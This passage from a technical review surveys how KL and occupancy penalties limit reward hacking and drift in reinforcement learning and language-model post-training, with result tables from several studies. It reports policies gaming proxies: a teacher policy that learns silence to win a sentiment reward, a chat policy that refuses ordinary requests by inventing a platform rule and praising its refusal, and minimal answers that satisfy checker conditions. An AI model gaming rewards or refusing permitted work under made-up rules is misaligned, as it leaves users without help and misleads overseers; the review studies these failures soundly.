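The experiment compared this penalty with five others. Each penalty used either KL or chi-squared divergence to compare action probabilities, visited states or state-action pairs. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty weight. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

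| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
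| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action pairs, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, training on the proxy made the true reward much lower than the reference policy's on all five tasks. In glucose control, the usual KL penalty on actions prevented this drop but brought no improvement over the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs closed 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. In the traffic task, the chi-squared penalty closed 84% of the gap and the KL penalty on actions closed 70%. In the pandemic task, none of the penalties closed more than 21%, so staying close to the reference policy ruled out most of the possible improvement.

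Occupancy penalties did not always work better than action penalties. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states barely improved on the reference and did worse than both action penalties. The KL penalty on states had a good median, but its standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have performed very badly. Part of the reason may be that the traffic rewards include a term for acceleration, while the theorem covers penalties on states alone only if the reward doesn't depend on the action. In the pandemic task, though, penalties on states did better than penalties on state-action pairs.

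The table makes every method look better than it would in practice, because the team tried a range of weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best *true* reward, which a real designer can't measure. A heavy enough penalty holds the policy at the reference, so no method tuned this way should score much below the reference. The occupancy and chi-squared penalties also did well over a wider range of weights than the action penalties did, which is more useful to a designer.

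### When the distance estimate is wrong

The penalty is accurate only if the discriminator's estimates are. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the original program updates the discriminator only a few times per round of training, which leaves its estimates inaccurate. The resulting policies still visited some state-action pairs that the reference never visits, where the penalty should be very large. Training the discriminator for longer, with no other changes, made those visits much rarer.

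They also replaced the objective. Suppose the designer knows only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy. Many reward functions fit that description, and the new method trains the policy to do well under the worst of them. Rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and let m be the new policy's average. Its worst possible true gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then

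r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

The new formula never gives a lower value than the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, because it is the exact minimum over all the rewards that fit. In the earlier kerb example with r = 0.56, the robot that cut through traffic 10% of the time had a true loss of 0.50. The older bound allowed a loss of up to 0.67, while the new formula gives exactly 0.50. For the robot that crossed at the signal more often, the new formula raises the guaranteed gain only from 0.049 to 0.054, although the actual gain was 0.40.

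In the same five tasks, the new method had better worst-case rewards than the original and roughly comparable true rewards. The better worst-case rewards are unsurprising, because the method trains on them. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

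Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case reward, which a designer can calculate. They acknowledge that it is hard to say which worst case is meaningful when the real correlation is unknown. Their discriminator detected no unvisited state-action pairs for any policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. They suggest that it may have missed rare events outside the reference policy's experience, which are the events a penalty most needs to catch.

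### When no penalty weight works

Even with a perfect measure of distance, a penalty can favor honest improvement over both the reference policy and a hack only if the honest improvement gains more proxy reward per unit of distance than the hack does. Suppose the reference earns a proxy reward of 10, an honest improvement earns 14 at a distance of 2, and a hack earns 30 at a distance of 4. The honest policy beats the reference only if the penalty weight is below 2, and it beats the hack only if the weight is above 8, so no weight works. If the hack were at a distance of 12, any weight between 1.6 and 2 would work.

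Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for such a weight in four grid worlds. For each world they trained three policies:

- a safe policy, trained in a version of the world without the opportunity to hack, which served as the reference
- a hacking policy, trained on the proxy
- an honest policy, trained on the true reward

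They then calculated each policy's proxy reward and how far its occupancy was from the reference policy's, and checked whether any weight ranked the honest policy above the other two. Their learning algorithm produces policies that always take the action with the highest estimated value, so they added randomness in two ways. One version chose actions with higher estimated values more often (softmax), and the other took the highest-valued action but acted at random 5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of ten runs in which some weight ranked the honest policy first.

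| Randomness and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, diamonds earn +1 per step and rocks −1, but flipping a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to +10. This increase in reward outweighs a large difference in distance. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut without losing proxy reward when no supervisor is present. The shortcut saves only a few steps, which probably explains why a penalty could work there.

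The tomato results can be reconciled with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose best penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17 in a similar world. Opryshko and colleagues ranked finished policies and didn't train any with the penalty. Penalised training might have found a compromise that beat the reference without matching the honest policy, which would count as a success in Laidlaw's experiment but a failure in Opryshko's. The experiments also used different reference policies. Still, the grid-world check shows that a penalty can make the best honest policy unreachable, even if someone chooses the weight with full knowledge of the true reward.

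Their own method preserves the agent's early estimates of reward instead of keeping the agent close to a reference policy. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies by the agent's current estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The method performed as well as training on the true reward in all four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. It needs early data that contain no hacking, and in Tomato Watering it also needed a model of the world that the trick didn't affect.

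### Language models trained too far

The usual picture of reward hacking in language models comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward function as the true reward and a simpler one as the proxy, and the two agreed closely on the original model's answers. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, as optimisation increases, measured by KL divergence from the original model, the true reward rises and then falls, roughly in an upside-down parabola, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

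Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not measurably increase true reward. Plausibly, the penalty mainly determines how far along the curve training goes, so stopping early would work about as well.

This reading also fits the chatbot column in the table from Laidlaw and colleagues. Without a penalty, the true reward ended at 9.16, far past its peak. With the best KL penalty it ended at 16.81, so the penalty prevented a collapse. But that was only 0.44 above the reference, and individual runs varied by about 0.27. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better, at 16.94, and varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The column has no entry for training on the true reward because the team found that, with enough training, a policy could hack the large reward model too.

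### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether their warning about imitated references matters in practice. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text, to imitate people. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the policy wrote the teacher's, with Mixtral as its reference.

After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. Student happiness is a plausible sign of good teaching, but nobody would want a teacher to put it above everything else.

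The team first tried the usual KL penalty at a fixed weight and couldn't make it work. Once the policy found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a weight high enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning anything. They then built a network that cannot exceed a given KL divergence, which set a strict limit for each conversation. During training they gradually raised the limit to its final value of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because its policy got much less reward than the others.

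With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student soon did the same. The classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. A cheerful reply earns more, but more silent exchanges fit in a conversation. If a normal exchange takes 50 tokens and a silent one takes 10, a conversation has room for 5 normal exchanges, worth at most 5 points, or 25 silent ones, worth 12.5.

Almost all of the KL divergence from silence comes at the start. Mixtral assigns a very low probability to the first empty line, but after a few it predicts more, because the text has established the pattern, so continuing adds almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for more exchanges and again added divergence essentially only once. A KL budget of 10 nats was too small for the policy to change the spacing or ensure that the student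 stayed silent, but the policy still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

A policy can turn any behaviour that the reference shows with probability p into a certainty with a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the reference. A divergence of 10 nats is therefore enough to make a one-in-22,026 behaviour certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the model that imitates people but more than 10 nats from the people themselves.

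They also lengthened the conversations without changing the total budget, which lowered the average KL divergence per token. The lower average did not make the teacher behave more normally. The share of empty lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The percentages below have 95% margins of error between 2 and 5 points.

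| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against the 20-nat policy | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The tighter budget limited the damage, but both policies were still clearly worse than the untrained model. There were only six runs, and discarding the weakest learner makes hacking look somewhat more typical than it was. That selection is defensible because the question was what a capable optimiser would do with the budget. The experiment doesn't test the theorem about unprecedented events, because the teacher didn't need a new event to fall silent. It does show that a language model can behave very differently from the original with little total divergence.

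### Penalties too weak to matter

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues reported a larger test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained chat models on scores from 0 to 9 given by a language-model judge. They used the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the true reward, and had trained the smaller judges to reproduce its scores. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, every policy ended up hacking them. The training judge's scores rose close to the maximum while those from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

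The team then tested KL penalties with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy and their largest judge of this kind, which had 14 billion parameters. They found similar hacking at every penalty weight they tried (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

How this kind of training applies the penalty helps explain the result. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, rescales their rewards to a standard deviation of 1, and averages the KL divergence over the tokens of each answer. Suppose a 500-token answer is 50 nats from the reference in total, well above the budget that silenced the teacher. That is 0.1 nats per token, so even at a weight of 0.1 the penalty is only 0.01, compared with reward differences of about 1. The sweep shows that penalties of the usual size don't prevent this hacking, but it doesn't show what a much stronger one would do.

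The same study shows how misleading a stand-in for the true reward can be. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b also gave the resulting policies very high scores, and hacking seemed to have disappeared. The researchers then read about 100 answers from one of these policies. It consistently refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it and praised its own refusal. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy prohibited writing text, and gpt-oss-120b gave this answer 9 out of 9. These runs used no KL penalty, so they don't test the effect of keeping a policy close to its reference. But they are a reason to read the answers in any experiment that uses a model in place of human judgement.

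Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found a similar problem when a simple program gives the reward. The program checks whether an answer meets conditions in the request, such as including exactly five numbers, but not whether the answer is any good. One leading model met the five-number condition with little more than "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

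The team trained five versions of small models on this reward with a KL weight of 0.001. Their average score for meeting the conditions rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but their average score for answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

The proposed remedy, CALIF, also uses closeness to the reference model but measures it differently. Before training, the reference model answers each request twice, once with the conditions and once without. CALIF then calculates the probability the reference model assigns to each answer given the request alone, averaged over tokens. These two values are the ends of a band. An answer that meets at least one condition earns a small bonus if its own probability lies within the band, but nothing if it lies above.

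The upper limit is necessary because a policy that earns more reward for more probable text learns to repeat phrases, which are easy to predict. With CALIF and the same KL weight, quality stayed at 4.59 and the score for meeting the conditions rose to 34.6. Yoon and colleagues therefore gave up more than half of the gain in that score to keep the answers useful. A plain KL penalty compares the policy with the reference on the full prompt, including the conditions, so it doesn't separately measure whether an answer still fits the underlying request.

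### Keeping the right answers but losing the methods

A strong enough penalty can always prevent hacking by keeping the policy from changing, but it is hard to find a weight that prevents the damage and still allows improvement. *ARMOR* looked for such a weight in training on mathematics problems, where the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. After a while, the model kept improving on the training problems while its score on competition problems outside the training set fell. This isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the reward was sound.

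The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model until its score on those competition problems peaked, then continued training from that point, with the best version as the reference for a KL penalty. KL weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline in score. A weight of 1 prevented it, but the model then stopped improving.

They measured the divergence in both directions to find out why. As the weight increased, the reverse KL divergence, which training penalises, fell sharply, but the forward KL divergence fell much more slowly. The model was concentrating on a few solution methods and abandoning others that the reference model still used.

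Suppose the reference uses ten methods equally often and the new policy uses one of them almost always, leaving a total probability of one in a thousand for the other nine. The reverse divergence is 2.3 nats and the forward divergence is 5.9. If the total for the other nine then falls to one in a million, the forward divergence rises to 12.1 nats while the reverse stays at 2.3. A penalty on the reverse divergence therefore barely increases as the policy loses methods that might have worked on new problems.

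Instead of a penalty, ARMOR uses correct solutions from the reference. For every training problem, it adds one such solution to those the current policy produced. The solution must be correct because learning from the reference's wrong answers pushed the policy away from the reference and made training less stable. Adding the correct solutions was enough to stop the decline. ARMOR also optimises a mixture of the new policy and the reference, which allowed further improvement. After 200 more training steps, accuracy on the 2024 competition problems rose from 37.1% to 43.0%. The team also used the 2024 problems to choose the best version, so the rise on the 2025 problems, from 15.2% to 18.1%, is the fairer estimate. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, improved more, from 28.1% to 34.5% on the 2025 problems.

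### When the penalty removes a benefit

A KL penalty can also preserve a fault that training would otherwise have corrected. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this with a network small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The network has 101,706 parameters and learns to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, a total of 64 questions. The program that checks its answers is deliberately flawed, so that for each question it accepts the correct answer and one particular wrong answer.

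With this kind of reward, every accepted answer earns 1, so the reward-tilted formula multiplies the probability of each accepted answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), before normalisation. Suppose the reference gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 5% of the time. At β = 0.3 these become about 85% and 11%, and the ratio is still eight to one. The optimal penalised policy gives fewer rejected answers than the reference, but the same share of its accepted answers are wrong, whatever the value of β.

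Ordinary training doesn't follow this prediction, because all 64 questions share one network. If a wrong answer is rewarded on only one question, the network learns to avoid it on the other 63, which also makes it less likely on that one. In the original network, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each question had a different rewarded wrong answer. When all 64 had the same one, the average was 16.0%, and ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared when each question had its own copy of the network.

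They then added a KL penalty to the case where the reward accepted a different wrong answer for each question. At a weight of 0.3, the share of wrong answers among the rewarded ones returned to its original level, as the formula predicts. Accuracy after training was 82.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty, because the penalty also preserved the original network's mistakes.

Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the original mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach. It should help, for example, when every question accepts the same wrong answer and the learning rate is higher. In those runs, the wrong share of rewarded answers rose by 60 percentage points, so a pull back towards the original 12.8% would be a large improvement. The network is tiny and the researchers planted the flaw, so the effect sizes may not carry over to large models.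 The prediction about the optimal policy applies to any model with a pass-or-fail reward. A designer can learn which case applies only by checking whether the rewarded answers are correct, which the automatic checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

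## How far large models drift in further training: experiments and developers' reports

A policy can drift even when its reward is sound. For example, training a chatbot on chemistry may make it worse at following instructions or less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers call this loss of old abilities *catastrophic forgetting*. It matters for safety because the lost abilities may include the ones that led people to trust the model.

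### Learning a new task without losing old ones

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two usual ways of teaching a trained model something new. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of correct answers, which in this study mostly came from stronger models. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team left out the KL penalty, so the objective did not penalize the model for moving away from its original version.

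The team trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, and measured what it forgot on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Because a model can forget less by learning less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved.

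Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while barely changing scores on earlier tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered those scores. The drop was sharpest when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the team used a network small enough to train about 500 times per method. It first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then trained further on the digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as any even digit, and many different policies could score perfectly. Accuracy on clothes fell as the forward KL divergence between the original and new policies, measured on the digits, rose, whichever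 method had trained the network. A quadratic function of that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93% and total variation 80%, while no measure of change in the network's weights or internal activity explained more than 58%.

This is useful because a developer can measure drift on the new task without listing everything the model could do before. The evidence is weaker for language models, where the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation, compared with 96% for the small network, which is the figure Lambert quotes. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates, and they can't yet explain why a larger change on the new task harms performance on old tasks more.

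### Why a policy's own samples keep it near

Reinforcement learning of this kind is *on-policy*, meaning that it trains on samples from the current policy. With a pass-or-fail reward, it raises the probabilities of the correct answers the policy already produces, so in effect it aims for the current policy restricted to correct answers. Let p be the current policy, S the set of correct answers, and p(S) their total probability. Any policy q that is always correct satisfies

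KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p restricted to S) + ln(1/p(S)).

The last term is the same for every such q. The restricted policy makes the first term zero, so it is the closest perfect policy.

Suppose the digit network, when shown a 4, gives each even label a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. Restricting it to even labels raises each even label to 20%, at a KL divergence of 0.105 nats from the original. Labelling every even digit "0" is equally correct, but a network that learned those labels perfectly would be 1.71 nats from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues used that labelling in one of their SFT runs.

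They proved that repeated steps of this kind lead to the closest perfect policy the model can represent. The proof covers one-step tasks with a pass-or-fail reward and a family of policies simpler than neural networks, so it explains the tendency but does not guarantee it in neural networks. The proof also concerns reverse KL, although forward KL was a slightly better predictor of forgetting.

If closeness is what matters, SFT should do just as well when its data keep the policy close to the starting model. The team tested this by calculating the closest perfect labelling of the digits and training on it with SFT. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, they also checked whether learning from wrong answers explained the difference. Models trained on their own samples stayed closer and forgot less, whether or not they also learned from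 wrong answers.

In an experiment summarised by Lambert, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested performance in new conditions rather than on old tasks. They trained a model to navigate streets by compass directions, then tested it with relative directions such as left and right. The original model scored 80.8% on that test. Reinforcement learning with compass directions raised the score to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%.

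### When drift and forgetting come apart

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their tests of forgetting included two safety benchmarks. The table gives results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss on other tasks | RL gain | RL loss on other tasks |
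|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In one extreme case, SFT on arithmetic puzzles cut the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of ordinary conversation from 41.6% to zero. When the model was trained on the same puzzles with reinforcement learning instead, its win rate was 42.0%.

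These reinforcement-learning runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Removing the penalty made little difference to the trade-off, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore credit the on-policy data, not the penalty, with preventing most of the forgetting.

They also tested how fresh the data must be. SFT on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The first result is hard to reconcile with the geometric argument, because the original model's correct answers are samples from exactly the closest perfect policy. After training on such samples to follow instructions, the smallest Llama model had a KL divergence of 52.4 from the original, compared with 2.6 after reinforcement learning. The model probably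 drifted so far because it memorised the few answers it saw for each question, which would be harder with fresh samples.

Chen and colleagues also question whether KL divergence predicts forgetting as well as *RL's Razor* suggests. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52, so divergence accounted for only 27% of the variation in forgetting. The smaller Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks after SFT on general knowledge, at a divergence of just 3.0, while the smallest Llama model lost nothing after reinforcement learning on arithmetic, at a divergence of 70.6. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, and part of the mismatch probably comes from pooling tasks whose answers differ in length. Within every task they report, reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss. KL divergence may therefore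 help a developer compare training methods on one task, but these results give no single value that is safe for all tasks.

A simulation by the same team suggests when the protection might fail. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves, and trained a simple policy to cover the new one. When the policy had only one peak, it had to move that peak, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. When the policy had two peaks, it could move the spare one, and reinforcement learning left the old peak almost intact. But as the team placed the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting in this case too. A robot in conditions very unlike its training may lose the protection in the same way, because its policy may have no spare peak close to the new task.

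### Choosing the data to limit drift

Reinforcement learning can't teach an answer that the model never produces, so developers still need supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) limits the drift that SFT causes by choosing which examples to train on. The developer supplies a large pool of examples, a small set that defines the new skill, and a set of reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

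For a small change Δθ in the model's weights, the KL divergence on the reference prompts is approximately

½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ.

The matrix F, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction of change in the weights alters the answers to those prompts. SAFE-DRIFT looks for the change that most improves the new skill within a drift budget and a limit on the size of Δθ. When both limits bind, the best change points in the direction

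−(F + αI)⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the new skill, I is the identity matrix, and α depends on the two limits. The program then picks training examples whose combined gradients come close to producing that change. Suppose two directions improve the skill equally, but one has an F value of 25 and the other a value of 1. With α = 1, the best change moves 13 times as far in the second direction.

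A drift of 0.02 nats can raise the average probability of any set of bad answers by up to 10 percentage points, by the same √(KL/2) bound that applies to rewards between 0 and 1.

Jung and colleagues tested SAFE-DRIFT on two model families. When they trained models to code on 15% of the available examples, the measured KL drift was 31% to 60% lower than after training on all of them. Part of this reduction presumably comes from training on less data. Among the methods compared, SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest measured drift on only two of the five models. Its drawback was clearer on a medical task, where accuracy rose by 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 for other ways of choosing data. A truthfulness score fell by 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 to 8.3 for the others.

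The method can protect only behaviour that the reference prompts bring out. Jung and colleagues also warn that it may not work for reinforcement learning, because their formula assumes a small change in the weights, whereas many updates can add up to a large one.

### Moving the reference

In a long reinforcement-learning run, a penalty for distance from the original model can block further improvement. One remedy is a *reference reset*, which periodically makes the current policy the new reference for the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this on models that summarise Reddit posts. One reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a second stood in for the true reward. The table shows how often the second model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's.

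| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The gains did not carry over to a broader set of instructions, where resets raised the smallest model's win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% but lowered a medium-sized model's from 27.6% to 27.1% and the largest model's from 52.8% to 49.2%.

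As in the kerb example, k rounds at β, resetting the reference each round, have the same optimum as a single round at β/k. Ackermann and colleagues also derived this, then tested whether resets do more than weaken the penalty. They compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Gradually weakening the penalty while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than resets did.

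They argue that training keeps changing the policy after the reward levels off, until small changes to the policy's weights barely affect the reward. They found that the reward model scored answers more accurately at that point, which gives the next round a better starting point. In their experiments, the size of the training gradient, the reward's sensitivity to small weight changes and the reward model's errors all fell together late in each round.

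Despite these results, the objection that repeated resets let total drift grow without limit still stands. As the number of rounds k increases, β/k approaches zero, and the optimal policy approaches whatever scores highest on the proxy. After ten rounds at β = 5, the kerb robot would cut through traffic 99.3% of the time. The runs in one of the summarisation comparisons lasted 1,500 steps with a reset every 200, which is too short to show what would happen after fifty resets.

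*RefineFly* changes its reference only once, between two planned stages. In the first stage, the drone practises with the original mix of scenes, and the reference is the original policy. In the second, it practises all scenes equally often, and the reference is the policy from the end of the first stage. If β stays the same, the formula implies that this change loosens the penalty about as much as halving β would. The designer can know the size of this effect in advance, which isn't possible with open-ended resets.

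The experiments support the KL penalty more clearly than the change of reference. Repeated practice on failed flights raised success on familiar maps from 48.2% to 56.2%, but lowered it on new maps from 42.9% to 31.2%. Adding the penalty without the two-stage schedule raised success on new maps to 37.5% and lowered it by 1.2 points on familiar ones. With the schedule, success on new maps reached 44.9%, but the mix of scenes changed along with the reference, so the comparison can't separate their effects. All the figures come from a single evaluation seed.

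### From a controlled penalty to none

The first developers to train language models on human preferences, in 2019, treated drift as a quantity to regulate. They chose a target KL divergence and adjusted the penalty weight throughout training. Lambert gives the rule:

error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so the penalty weight β rises by 2%. If the policy stays that far away, β doubles in 35 updates. When the divergence is below the target, β falls, which lets the policy drift further, toward the target. Runs with different random seeds ended up at the same distance from the original model, which made them easier to compare. Developers later went back to a small fixed weight, or to none.

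According to Lambert, several recipes from 2026 have no KL penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Kimi K3 has neither a penalty nor a reference policy. When Lambert and colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set the penalty's final weight to zero.

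One reason for the change is that many of these models learn from programs that check answers, which are harder to exploit than learned reward models. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with a rule-based check of mathematics answers reached 72.9% accuracy without a KL penalty and 72.4% with one. With a language model as the judge, it rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with the penalty but fell to 1.9% without it.

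Lambert's other reason is that agents' tasks have become long, often more than 20 turns. To save time, developers generate text with one program and calculate updates with another, and the first program's copy of the model may be several updates old. The two programs can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The policy being trained therefore differs from the one that produced its data, and these differences add up over a long task. TMax showed no instability in tasks of fewer than five turns, but instability increased beyond ten. Its developers considered this gap a more pressing problem than distance from the original model.

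Newer algorithms directly limit the gap between the sampling policy and the trained policy. DPPO, a 2026 method, replaces PPO's limit on probability ratios with an estimate of the total variation between the two policies at each token, and ignores tokens where it is too large. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the ratio is 10, far outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, but only 0.09 percentage points of probability have moved. If another token falls from 90% to 75%, the ratio is 0.83, which PPO accepts, although 15 points have moved. DPPO treats the second change as larger. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use their own rules to leave out tokens when the two policies differ too much.

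This makes sense for stable training, but it lets the probability of a rare dangerous action grow more than a limit on ratios would. And because newer versions keep replacing the sampling policy, these rules, like the single-update bounds, don't limit how far the policy moves in total.

### Successful models and ruined runs

*What Broke & Why*, a collection of practical lessons from November 2026, describes runs ruined by unchecked drift. It recommends a stronger penalty on drift or an earlier stop, but the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 dropped the penalty altogether.

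Reports that training without a KL penalty works and reports that it fails can both be true. Laboratories publish recipes for models that worked and rarely describe the runs they abandoned, while a guide to common failures collects the runs that went wrong. Neither kind of source can be used to estimate how often training without a penalty fails. Secondhand accounts can also conflict on basic facts. Lambert lists Kimi K2 among the models trained without a KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues list it among those that kept one.

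GLM-5 and Kimi K3 show that a developer can train a capable model without the penalty, but not whether the penalty would have helped, because each model also differs from its predecessor in data, rewards, size and software. TMax is better evidence on that question because its developers tried a penalty in their own recipe and found drawbacks both with and without it. Chen and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison and found that removing the penalty usually did little harm, but they trained their models for only two passes through 10,000 to 13,000 prompts.

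A good benchmark score doesn't show that a model has stayed close to trusted behaviour. A policy could become a hundred times more likely to take some rare dangerous action without visibly changing its average score. Developers who drop the KL penalty can still measure the drift. Lambert shows logs from an OLMo 2 run without the penalty (β = 0), in which the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the original model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this pattern healthy, but the logs alone can't confirm that, because the same divergence could come from many harmless changes of wording or from a few harmful changes in behaviour. To tell which, developers need to repeat the old safety tests on the new model.

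## Robot trials: noticing unfamiliar states and returning from them

Engineers have built systems that detect when a real robot is in an unfamiliar state and try to return it to a familiar one. These systems repeatedly estimate how familiar the current state is. If it is familiar enough, the task policy acts as usual. Otherwise, the system steers the robot back, stops it or calls a person.

Researchers tested five such systems on real robots between 2022 and late 2026, and in all five the task policy had learned by imitation. Four policies copied people. The fifth, which controlled a robot hand, copied a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Imitation and reinforcement learning have the same distribution problem, because each fits a network only to the states that occurred in training. Imitation policies probably benefit more from these systems, since they haven't practised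 recovering.

### Turning a direction into a movement

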